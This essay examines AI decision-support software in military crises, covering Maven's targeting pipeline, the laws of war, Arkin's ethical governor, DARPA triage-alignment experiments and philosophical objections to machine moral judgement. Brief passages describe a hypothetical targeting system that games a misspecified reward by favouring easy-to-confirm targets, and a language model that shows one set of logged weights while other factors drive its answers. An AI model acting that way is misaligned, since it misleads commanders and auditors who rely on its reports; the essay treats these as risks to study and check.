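# Moral reasoning by AI decision-support systems in military crises, and what a human-centred framework would require

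## What decision-support systems do in a military crisis

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Armed forces now build AI into this software to sort intelligence, identify possible targets and propose courses of action, which are the response options a staff presents to a commander. In a military crisis, the decision may be whether to use or escalate force, and it must be made quickly with uncertain information. Some writers want the software to weigh the ethics of that decision too. Others argue that no machine can do this, or that software should only help people do it themselves.

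The literature has no agreed definition of these systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes them by six functions. The software takes in and organises all kinds of data, generates information suited to a particular user, and lets users build their own displays. It also gives many people the same picture and passes results directly to other systems without retyping. Finally, it automates steps needed to carry out a decision, so users can get advice and act on it from the same screen.

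### Three levels of decision

At the lowest level, the software helps choose targets. An officer in charge of a corps's artillery might receive a list of likely threats in order of priority, with the friendly units best placed to engage each one. Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System all do roughly this kind of work.

The next level is planning operations, which includes deciding which aircraft fly tomorrow, which guns get ammunition, and what the force does if the enemy moves. The American cycle for planning daily air sorties takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten it greatly. Planning also involves prediction, where there is more reason for doubt. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists forecasts of combat outcomes among the proposed uses, and cites research that few tactical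 or operational models have ever been adequately validated unless they are based on physics. A missile's impact point can be calculated from known laws, but an opponent's next move cannot, and more data will not remove all of that uncertainty.

At the highest level, a government decides whether to use force at all. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that AI already shapes such decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysis, and that a direct role is "imminent and inevitable". Their evidence for this forecast includes reports that contractors have tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks, and agreements to supply commercial language models to defence agencies.

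Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles this way since the 1980s, when their operators allow it. Probasco and colleagues exclude physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a drone swarm, from decision support. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders make a similar distinction between speeding up the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it, and controlling it. At the highest level of decision-making, Erskine and Miller separate automated self-defence, which could start a war by itself, from systems that advise leaders. Though clear on paper, the distinction depends in practice on how much the person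 who approves a recommendation actually decides.

### An invented case: the launcher

The following case is an invention and describes no real event.

- A missile launcher stands beside an apartment block. The commander has to decide within 12 minutes.
- The chance that the launcher is genuine, and not a decoy, is 0.8.
- A strike would destroy it. The expected civilian toll of a strike is 6 deaths, whether or not the launcher is genuine.
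- A genuine launcher left alone has a 0.3 chance of later firing on a city and killing 40 people.
- A drone pass would settle whether it is a decoy. The pass takes 8 minutes, and there is a 1 in 4 chance that the launcher leaves first. It cannot fire before it leaves.

### From sensor data to a commander's approval

Suppose the commander learned of the launcher through software like Maven. The most detailed public description of that system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, on unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the system, and on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

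A decision-support system first collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the installation at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models then scan the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. By then people have already made two value judgements, choosing which kinds of object the model looks for and how strong the resemblance must be. A lower threshold produces more false alarms but misses fewer real targets, so whoever sets it decides which error is worse, probably months before the crisis.

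A model that searches for launchers will not identify the people in an apartment block unless somebody searches for them too. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that much of the useful information about civilians is in free text and other irregular forms, and that the volume of data and the speed of targeting make it very difficult to incorporate by hand. Palantir sells a tool with an optional feature that can scan such material for signs of civilians at risk.

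An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, so this too is a judgement about values. It also matters whether the commander is told about any remaining doubt. In the invented case, the commander knows that the chance of a genuine launcher is 0.8, but a display could just as easily show only the word "launcher".

Confirmed targets are ranked by priority, and somebody has to define what makes a target important. If the software learns its ranking from feedback, that definition may drift. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical system whose trainers reward a slightly wrong goal, so it learns to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm over valuable ones that are harder to confirm. This fault is plausible because confirmed targets are easy to count.

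Next the software matches the target with a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target and compares the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. CSIS adds that the interface includes information about civilian populations, but the ranking may not account for it. A list sorted by time to strike puts the aircraft that can strike soonest at the top, regardless of what is near the target.

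Every entry on such a list is also a strike. The drone pass in the invented case, or the choice to leave the launcher alone, would appear only if a designer had allowed for options other than attack. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, calls this effect the "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees. Even a careful officer may then miss the best course because it was not on the list.

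Finally, a human commander approves or refuses the strike. Under British targeting doctrine, as the same commentary describes it, a legal adviser advises whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser advises whether it should, because a lawful strike may still wreck ceasefire talks or turn a local community against the force. If the commander approves, the user can order the strike from the same interface and watch its effects through the same sensors.

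### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the Maven Smart System in 2020. In later exercises, the corps showed that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though this does not establish that the smaller team made better choices. Large language models came later through Palantir's partnership with Anthropic, whose model Claude lets users question the system in ordinary language.

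The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign that the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury.

On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and that AI tools were helping staff to sift data in seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no system. At a later briefing, during a ceasefire, he repeated that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, did link Maven to the campaign, saying at an event in September that it had helped the military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart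 System* (Harper, 2026). At the same event another official, James Mazol, said Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

These statements establish that Maven helped and at what scale, but Cooper and Stanley gave no error rate and did not say how many recommendations officers had refused. Admiral Frank Bradley of US Special Operations Command spoke with less confidence, telling a conference that troops must be "very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

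The more specific claims in press reports come from unnamed sources. The Washington Post's sources, as summarised in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), said that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS reports the same fivefold gain, but its source is an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the two accounts are not independent. The campaign struck far fewer targets than the system could reportedly process. After three weeks it was hitting between 300 and 500 a day, according to a CSIS figure in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

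The military used Anthropic's Claude in combat while the government was trying to remove it. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), from late November, is the newest account. At that point, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. O'Connor cites Axios's sources as saying that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the first-day strike that hit a school in the city of Minab.

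Former officials who spoke to O'Connor thought the software had largely done what it was built to do. Steven Feldstein, once a deputy assistant secretary of state, said that it maximises the number of targets without anyone asking whether more strikes bring victory. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, was more worried that nobody checks the results afterwards, and said that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

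The experts differ on how speed affects judgement. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but offers evidence only for the speed. Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding. The War on the Rocks commentary divides the first day by its reported thousand strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision. This is only a rough measure of tempo, because it assumes that decisions came one after another, whereas many teams work at once and planners had prepared targets beforehand. There is no public information on how long anyone spent on a given recommendation, which would bear directly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

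### The legal rules

International humanitarian law governs how parties fight, regardless of who started the war. Three of its rules apply to any recommendation to strike. Their standard wording is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding customary law.

*Distinction* permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A working launcher meets this test, but an apartment block ordinarily does not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are.

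*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The Protocol sets no ratio between the two. Lawyers assess the decision by what a reasonable commander could have known when making it, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

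The duty to take *precautions* applies before and during an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. In the launcher case, the drone pass is an obvious candidate for a feasible precaution, but time pressure and the risk of losing the launcher are arguments against it.

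A decision to go to war falls under different law. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

### Three theories of ethics

Law leaves many lawful choices open, and the writers who want software to reason about them draw mostly on three traditions.

According to duty-based ethics, or deontology, some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Immanuel Kant, its best-known proponent, argued that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In war, the clearest such duty is never to kill civilians on purpose. Since nearly every war kills some civilians, many in this tradition add the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend may be permissible, provided it is neither the means to the goal nor out of proportion to it. On this view,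 the deaths in the apartment block would differ in kind from deaths in a bombing meant to terrorise. The theory gives less guidance on how many unintended deaths are too many.

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed, measures results by total well-being. When results are uncertain, the usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Programmers like this method because it already has the form of a computation. However, it requires moral weights, which are numbers for how much one kind of harm or good counts against another. Critics object that the method would justify deliberately killing innocent people whenever that option had the highest total. Some consequentialists reply that armies get better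 results in the long run by following firm rules than by calculating each time.

Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and starts from the person who decides. A good commander has courage, justice and above all practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what matters in a particular situation. People acquire this wisdom by practice and by studying exemplars, which are people or past decisions that serve as models of good judgement. Virtue ethics has no master rule or calculation to copy into software, though a program might compare a new decision with an exemplar. Critics often object that two admirable officers may disagree about the launcher, and that the theory offers an outsider no procedure for deciding which of them is right.

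### Moor's four levels of ethical machine

How a machine could use any of these theories depends on the kind of machine. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use has moral consequences. A mine-clearing robot is one because it spares soldiers from risking their lives. An *implicit ethical agent* has safe conduct built into its design but contains no representation of ethics. An example would be targeting software that blocks any coordinate on a list of hospitals. The software compares numbers, and its program does not include the reason for sparing hospitals.

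An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and calculates with them. Software at this level would take in the facts about the launcher, apply a principle such as proportionality or a set of moral weights, and recommend striking, waiting or holding fire. A *full ethical agent* can also understand and justify its moral judgements, and Moor associated this level with consciousness, intention and free will. The commander is a full ethical agent, and so a moral agent in the ordinary sense, able to act on moral reasons and bear responsibility. Moor thought explicit ethical agents were worth pursuing but expected them to be extremely difficult to build without a better understanding of both ethics and machine learning.

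## The case that a machine can weigh the ethics of using force

Some engineers and officials think they can build what Moor called an explicit ethical agent for war. David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used to doubt it. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones, which concluded that nobody could yet program a weapon for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas), which grew out of a June 2026 talk, he explains that generative AI has changed his mind. Omand writes about weapons that fire without a human decision, but his argument also applies to software that only makes recommendations, because that software has to do the same weighing.

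### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the fact that people in combat often make bad moral decisions out of fear, anger, exhaustion or haste. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, collected evidence for this in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Much of it comes from a 2006 report by the US Army's Office of the Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. On exhaustion, Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which 98% of surviving troops suffered some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous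 combat.

Stress also affects how people interpret facts. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin attributes this partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they expect and neglect whatever contradicts it.

Omand then argues that nobody needs to invent a new ethics for the machine, because the laws of war already supply one. Before a strike, a person has to ask whether the target is legitimate and how good the intelligence is. They must also estimate the military effect and the civilian deaths, judge whether the deaths are proportionate, and consider whether they could use another method or wait. Omand regards these questions as trade-offs between competing values, which he thinks a trained AI system could make using moral weights that commanders set. Others dispute that anyone can write such weights down.

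A machine could apply the rules on using force without human weaknesses. Arkin points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It could also combine information from more sources than a person can manage in the time available. A soldier who decides in three seconds under fire leaves no record of how they weighed the decision, but Omand notes that software can log the weights behind each decision for investigators to check later.

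The final step in the argument is that morality in war serves to protect civilians, and their protection depends on how an armed force behaves. If the strike on the launcher does not happen, the people in the apartment block survive, whether an officer held back out of compassion or a program blocked the attack. Omand therefore does not claim that machines can be moral agents in any deep sense. Arkin expects machines to make moral mistakes, but fewer than human soldiers do, and he accepted that it was too early to say whether his own project would succeed.

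Omand's own account of judgement makes part of this argument harder to accept. He believes that a sound decision needs both analysis and emotion, and that people apply their values through emotion. His machine would instead use values that people encoded beforehand, which can work only as far as those people foresaw what would matter in the case at hand.

He also argues from necessity. Missiles and drone swarms may leave a warship only seconds to respond, and he says that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that can kill without a human decision. If he is right, armed forces have a strong reason to want a machine that judges well, but that need is not evidence that such a machine is possible.

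### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the idea, called the *ethical governor*, in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out, and works in four steps.

1. Software turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It also checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Mission planners set that threshold beforehand.
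2. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation stops the attack.
3. It then looks for an obligation to attack. If the orders do not require force against this kind of target, the robot holds fire even when an attack would be lawful.
4. It estimates the harm that each weapon would do from each release point and searches for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm. A table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable for a target of that importance. If no combination stays within the limit, there is no attack.

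The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

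These tests show that the rules ran as written, but not that a robot could tell soldiers from mourners, because the simulation supplied the identification. The team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research.

The table in the fourth step contains the hardest moral judgement, which people made in advance. It sets how much collateral damage a target justifies according to its importance, rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 justifies no damage, 2 justifies low damage, 3 or 4 medium, and 5 high. The team described these values as purely hypothetical. Suppose that six expected deaths count as medium damage. The governor would then block the strike on the launcher if an officer had rated the target 2, but allow it if the officer had rated the target 3. The governor is still an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, but people decide how many deaths the strike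 can justify when they set the table's values and rate the target.

The certainty threshold may be more useful to the commander in the launcher case. With a threshold of 0.9, the governor would not permit an attack based on a 0.8 chance that the launcher is genuine. Arkin's design also allows the system to then look for better information, in this case through the drone pass. Even this simple check could bring back an option that a list of possible strikes leaves out.

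### The responsibility adviser

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate part of the design, called the responsibility adviser, which deals with the people who send the robot out. Before a mission, the operator has to confirm that they have had the right training and know of any changes to the prohibitions since then. The program then presents every obligation that authorises lethal force, with an explanation and a justification, and the operator ticks a box for each. It also shows similar past missions with ethicists' verdicts on them, which the operator has to acknowledge having read. The operator can give final authorisation only after completing all these steps.

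During the mission the robot never sets aside a legal prohibition by itself. A human can set one aside when facing what the just-war theorist Michael Walzer called an "imminent catastrophe", but the system first warns them of the consequences and requires them to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues think this answers much of the worry about who is to blame for a machine's crimes. The procedure would certainly produce a clear record, but operators might not understand what they were accepting, because someone in a hurry can tick a box without reading the text beside it.

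Arkin and colleagues wanted rules that a person could read and correct, so they kept machine learning out of the ethical components, apart from changes to the rules that an operator can inspect between missions. Omand, by contrast, became optimistic because of generative AI, which learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can read its rules in the same way. He expects such systems to make their weights explicit. However, a language model can display one set of weights while something else in its training determines the answer, so a log of weights is good evidence only if somebody has checked that the model follows them.

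### An ethical assistant for strategy

Arkin's governor evaluates one attack at a time. *An Ethically Assisted Future*, a paper that US Navy commander Aaron Robinson wrote for the Naval War College, proposes an "Ethical Assistant" for larger choices. It would show strategists whether a plan fits the values their country claims to hold.

He begins with a fictional disaster. In 2031 an American destroyer is sailing in disputed waters off Vietnam when about 60 fishing boats approach at night and turn on lights that blind the bridge crew. Minutes later the ship loses contact with its drones. The captain assumes China is attacking and switches on the automated defences, which sink 37 boats. The incident kills 753 people, and countries across the region expel American diplomats. The boats were in fact fishing, and a faulty encryption update on the ship had cut off the drones. Senior officers had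 been watching the Chinese fleet 1,000 miles away.

One part of the assistant would predict a range of outcomes for a plan, including how adversaries, allies and neutral countries are likely to respond. A second part would test those outcomes against the plan's objectives and against values the strategist has entered, such as how much collateral damage is acceptable. It would flag where the plan is most likely to depart from those values, so strategists who define the national interest differently would get different warnings. Robinson suggests that developers test the assistant on past wars to see whether it identifies the decisions that mattered.

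One of his arguments, which applies particularly to strategy, is that people's values change during a war. Heavy losses make them want revenge or accept methods they once rejected, and success tempts them to demand more than they went to war for. The assistant would keep comparing events with the values leaders declared at the start, and warn them of any departure. This seems a real advantage, although leaders could edit those values whenever the warnings became inconvenient.

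Robinson's assistant is a proposal, not a working system. Its weakest part is prediction, because it would have to forecast how whole societies respond to force, and researchers have adequately validated few models of even a single battle. If the forecasts are wrong, the ethical warnings will be wrong too. Robinson insists that humans must choose and that the assistant must never direct actions. His position is close to that of writers who want software only to support human reasoning, though his assistant would still do much of the moral analysis.

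### In the Moment

The largest practical effort has been in medicine. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme on battlefield triage, the decision about which casualties to treat first. Experienced medics often disagree, and there may be no single right answer. The programme therefore measures a particular expert's priorities and adjusts an algorithm to decide as that person would.

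Hu, Ray and colleagues ran an early experiment, reported in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios about six attributes: fairness, utilitarianism, risk aversion, sticking to protocol, continuing to care for current patients, and "moral desert", which means favouring patients who have behaved well. Each scenario offered answers that showed a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers defined the attribute for four language models and told them which level to aim for.

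They also tried a form of voting, in which they asked a model for five answers under the instruction they wanted and five under the opposite one. Each answer in the first set counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each in the second set counted as a vote against. The table shows how often each model picked the intended answer, first for high targets and then for low ones.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and voting |
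| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 13B | 49% / 51% | 80% / 76% | 83% / 86% |
| Mistral, 7B | 55% / 46% | 73% / 64% | 81% / 85% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55% / 45% | 69% / 55% | 75% / 75% |
| Falcon, 7B | 61% / 39% | 58% / 39% | 47% / 49% |

Three of the four models became much better at following the stated value. The task was fairly easy, since the link between answers and attributes was made obvious to a human reader. The low targets worked as well as the high ones, so the models could also follow an instruction to show low fairness, which means favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a later tool for comparing such systems, gives a similar example. With moral desert set high, the model chose to treat a person who had tried to stop a thief before the thief, on the ground that this person had more "moral merit".

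Kitware, a contractor on the programme, has since changed the method. According to its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the language model no longer makes the decision directly. It scores how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the expert's profile. This partly combines Arkin's readable rules with Omand's learned systems. A reviewer can see the target profile and the scores, though the scoring still happens inside the language model.

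The programme's main measure of success is whether people would hand over a decision. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals a set of decisions without saying whether an algorithm or a human had made them, and then to ask which decision-maker they would delegate to. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics, since medics made up 52 of the 75 people the team recruited. Each participant first answered questions that measured four priorities:

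- how far a patient's moral responsibility for the situation should count
- how far to favour patients from one's own unit
- how much weight to give one's own safety
- whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones.

The researchers then showed them decisions by algorithms that matched their priorities closely, matched them poorly or had no alignment at all.

When participants had to choose between an aligned algorithm and the unaligned baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60% before. Trust ratings also rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so most of the variation in trust had other causes.

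The 85% figure compares one algorithm with another, so it does not show that medics would prefer software to a human colleague. It also does not show that the decisions were right, because participants preferred software that matched their own priorities, and some of those priorities are questionable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so medics may not favour their own unit. A medic might trust an algorithm because it copied the medic's bias.

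British and American researchers ran similar trials at two British bases in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes the design but gives no results.

The programme has also moved further from decision support. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) described a second phase about mass-casualty triage, but Kitware now says that phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims at delegation with the human "off the loop". None of the published work concerns a decision to attack. A medic choosing between two patients is trying to save both, whereas the commander in the launcher case has to decide whether to kill people who have done nothing wrong.

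### What newer language models add

The models that Hu and colleagues tested are small and old by current standards. More recent evidence from civilian medicine also suggests that language models can apply a stated priority. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examines emergency triage, where a tool can underestimate how urgently a patient needs care or send someone with a minor complaint to an emergency department. The study found that telling capable models in plain language which error is worse moved their decisions in the intended direction. Much of one deployed tool's unsafe behaviour occurred because it had no such instruction.

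The researchers were also able to infer a model's priorities from its choices. This would help with the problem of logged weights, since an auditor could give a targeting model hundreds of invented cases, work out how it weighs civilian deaths against military gain, and compare the result with what the commander had specified.

In all of these experiments, a person had already named the value that mattered. Moral reasoning also involves noticing what matters when nobody has pointed it out, and arguing well about cases where values conflict. A model that follows an instruction to be unfair as reliably as an instruction to be fair has shown that it can take direction. That may be enough for Omand's purpose, since he wants commanders to set the weights, but taking direction is a much lesser ability than recognising that the weights are wrong for the case.

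### A frightened soldier or a trained staff

Arkin compares a calm machine with a soldier who is angry, exhausted or afraid, but decision-support software does not usually advise that soldier. The commander in the launcher case may be at a headquarters far from the fighting, with intelligence analysts, a legal adviser and perhaps a policy adviser. The launcher does not threaten their lives, so the machine's lack of self-preservation gives it little advantage over them. Survey answers from troops on patrol in Iraq are weak evidence of how often such a group makes bad decisions.

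Many of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists would also apply to machines. One is unclear orders, and software with a badly defined objective has the same problem. Another is pressure to produce a high body count, and software that ranks targets for a commander who wants more strikes has a similar problem. Arkin also notes that some forces kill civilians because they think it helps them to win. A machine that gave civilian lives the same weight as such a force does would do the same without hesitation.

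Some human emotions also protect people. Arkin cites a wartime US Army study in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have questioned that figure, but if reluctance to kill is at all common, removing emotion from the decision removes that restraint as well as anger.

Software can also be badly wrong, even though it feels no fear. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes a program that some American units in Iraq used to choose safe routes for convoys. It recommended a route where an attack then killed American soldiers. The program had rated the route as one of the safer ones because the data showed no recent attacks there. There had been none because convoys had stopped using the route, which had been one of the most dangerous in the area. A driver who had been there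 for a few months might have caught the mistake.

Supporters of the machine reply that trained staffs also fail, as the trained crew of the Vincennes did. They add that distance from danger brings its own problems. Arkin worries that people who kill from far away can stop thinking of the dead as human beings. A machine does not think of them as human beings either, but a designer can at least require it to count them every time.

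They can also argue that a force need not choose between a machine and a staff. The governor mainly serves to stop attacks, so a force could use it alongside its advisers as a second opinion. If the officers stayed just as careful, adding the governor could only prevent strikes they would otherwise have approved. Some of those strikes might have been justified, and waiting can also lead to deaths, as it could in the launcher case. The officers might also take less care if they knew a program was checking their work.

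Supporters add that the machine need not be perfect. Pfaff proposes that where an operator cannot intervene, commanders should use a system only if they can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers. That standard is reasonable when a drone swarm is seconds from a warship, because there is no time for legal advice and Omand himself thinks the ethical problems at sea are often simpler than those in a crowded city. In a crisis that allows 12 minutes or several days, the software would have to do better than experienced people who can question the evidence and one another, and none of the experiments described here made that comparison.

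## The case that moral judgement cannot be left to computation

Many critics would object to letting software decide on the use of force even if it outperformed a trained staff. Writers often treat these critics' objections as one, but some depend on the prediction that the machine will give wrong answers, while others would apply even if it never made a mistake. Most of these critics have written about autonomous weapons, so their conclusions do not necessarily apply to software that only advises.

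### Judgement and rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One rests on what they call the anti-codifiability thesis, which holds that nobody can write moral judgement as a set of rules for a computer to follow. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that this thesis matters if a weapon that chooses its own targets has to replicate human moral judgement.

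Moral principles can still be useful if the thesis is true. Utilitarians and Kantians rely on principles, but many accept that applying them takes judgement. Mill thought human affairs were too complicated for any rule of conduct to hold without exceptions. In the launcher case, the commander has to decide whether six expected deaths would be excessive, and the rule of proportionality does not settle that. A further rule about how to apply proportionality would also take judgement to apply.

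Purves and colleagues argue that moral judgement requires at least one of several human abilities, such as perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, using moral imagination, or adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. They think a robot cannot have any of these abilities, even in principle.

The argument fits Arkin's governor well, because people wrote the governor's rules. It fits a language model less well, because the model learns from examples, as people learn much of their moral judgement. A machine might therefore learn to judge even if nobody can write the rules down. Critics can answer that no machine could have the necessary abilities, however it learned, but that claim about machine minds needs its own defence.

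In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, doubts that learning from examples would help. He points out that most people can be wrong about ethics, as they were about slavery, so a model that learned from common opinion would learn its errors. He also denies that there is a body of ethical truths to use as training data. However, human officers learn from the same imperfect society. The remaining, more practical worry is that a model could match past judgements closely and still go wrong in a new kind of case.

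### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection from Purves and colleagues applies even if the machine gets the answers right. They imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members, though he attacks only lawful targets, and a sociopath who follows all the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight.

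Purves and colleagues explain this unease with an old idea in just war theory, that acting rightly in war requires a right intention. They argue that a machine has no such intentions because they think it cannot treat facts as reasons. On one philosophical account, treating a fact as a reason requires something like a belief that it counts in favour of an action, and on another, the fact has to strike the person in a certain way when they think about acting. Purves and colleagues think AI can do neither, so deploying autonomous weapons would resemble a national policy of recruiting sociopaths. They accept that some sociopaths will get into any army, but see an important difference between failing to screen them all out and deliberately sending large numbers of them to fight.

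Many people will reply that motives matter less than results. The families in the apartment block would be safer with a sociopath who reliably obeyed the law than with a decent soldier who made more mistakes. The objection about motives also seems to apply to driverless cars, which may have to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash.

Purves and colleagues call their objection *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against the machine but other reasons can outweigh it. One of their examples is a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without having the right reasons, but it would also spare civilians whom an ordinary mine would kill. Purves and colleagues accept that both facts matter to the final judgement, and that autonomous weapons could be permissible if they were morally much better than human soldiers.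 Their argument therefore gives a reason against such weapons but does not justify an absolute ban.

### A being with nothing to lose

Sparrow's main argument concerns what it means to face a moral decision. He imagines a man named Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment, the father would probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

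Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage. Nobody would call Brian shallow for trusting the app, but Adam seems to have avoided thinking about his father at all. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but only Adam can make his decision, and if he comes to regret it, he will feel remorse for what he did, not for what the app calculated.

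A machine cannot be in Adam's position, because its decisions are not decisions *for it*. To say that a machine felt remorse, people would have to make sense of the idea that guilt had ruined its life, or that forgiveness had changed it. Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine for which this would be true. He also thinks nobody can hold a machine responsible for a moral decision.

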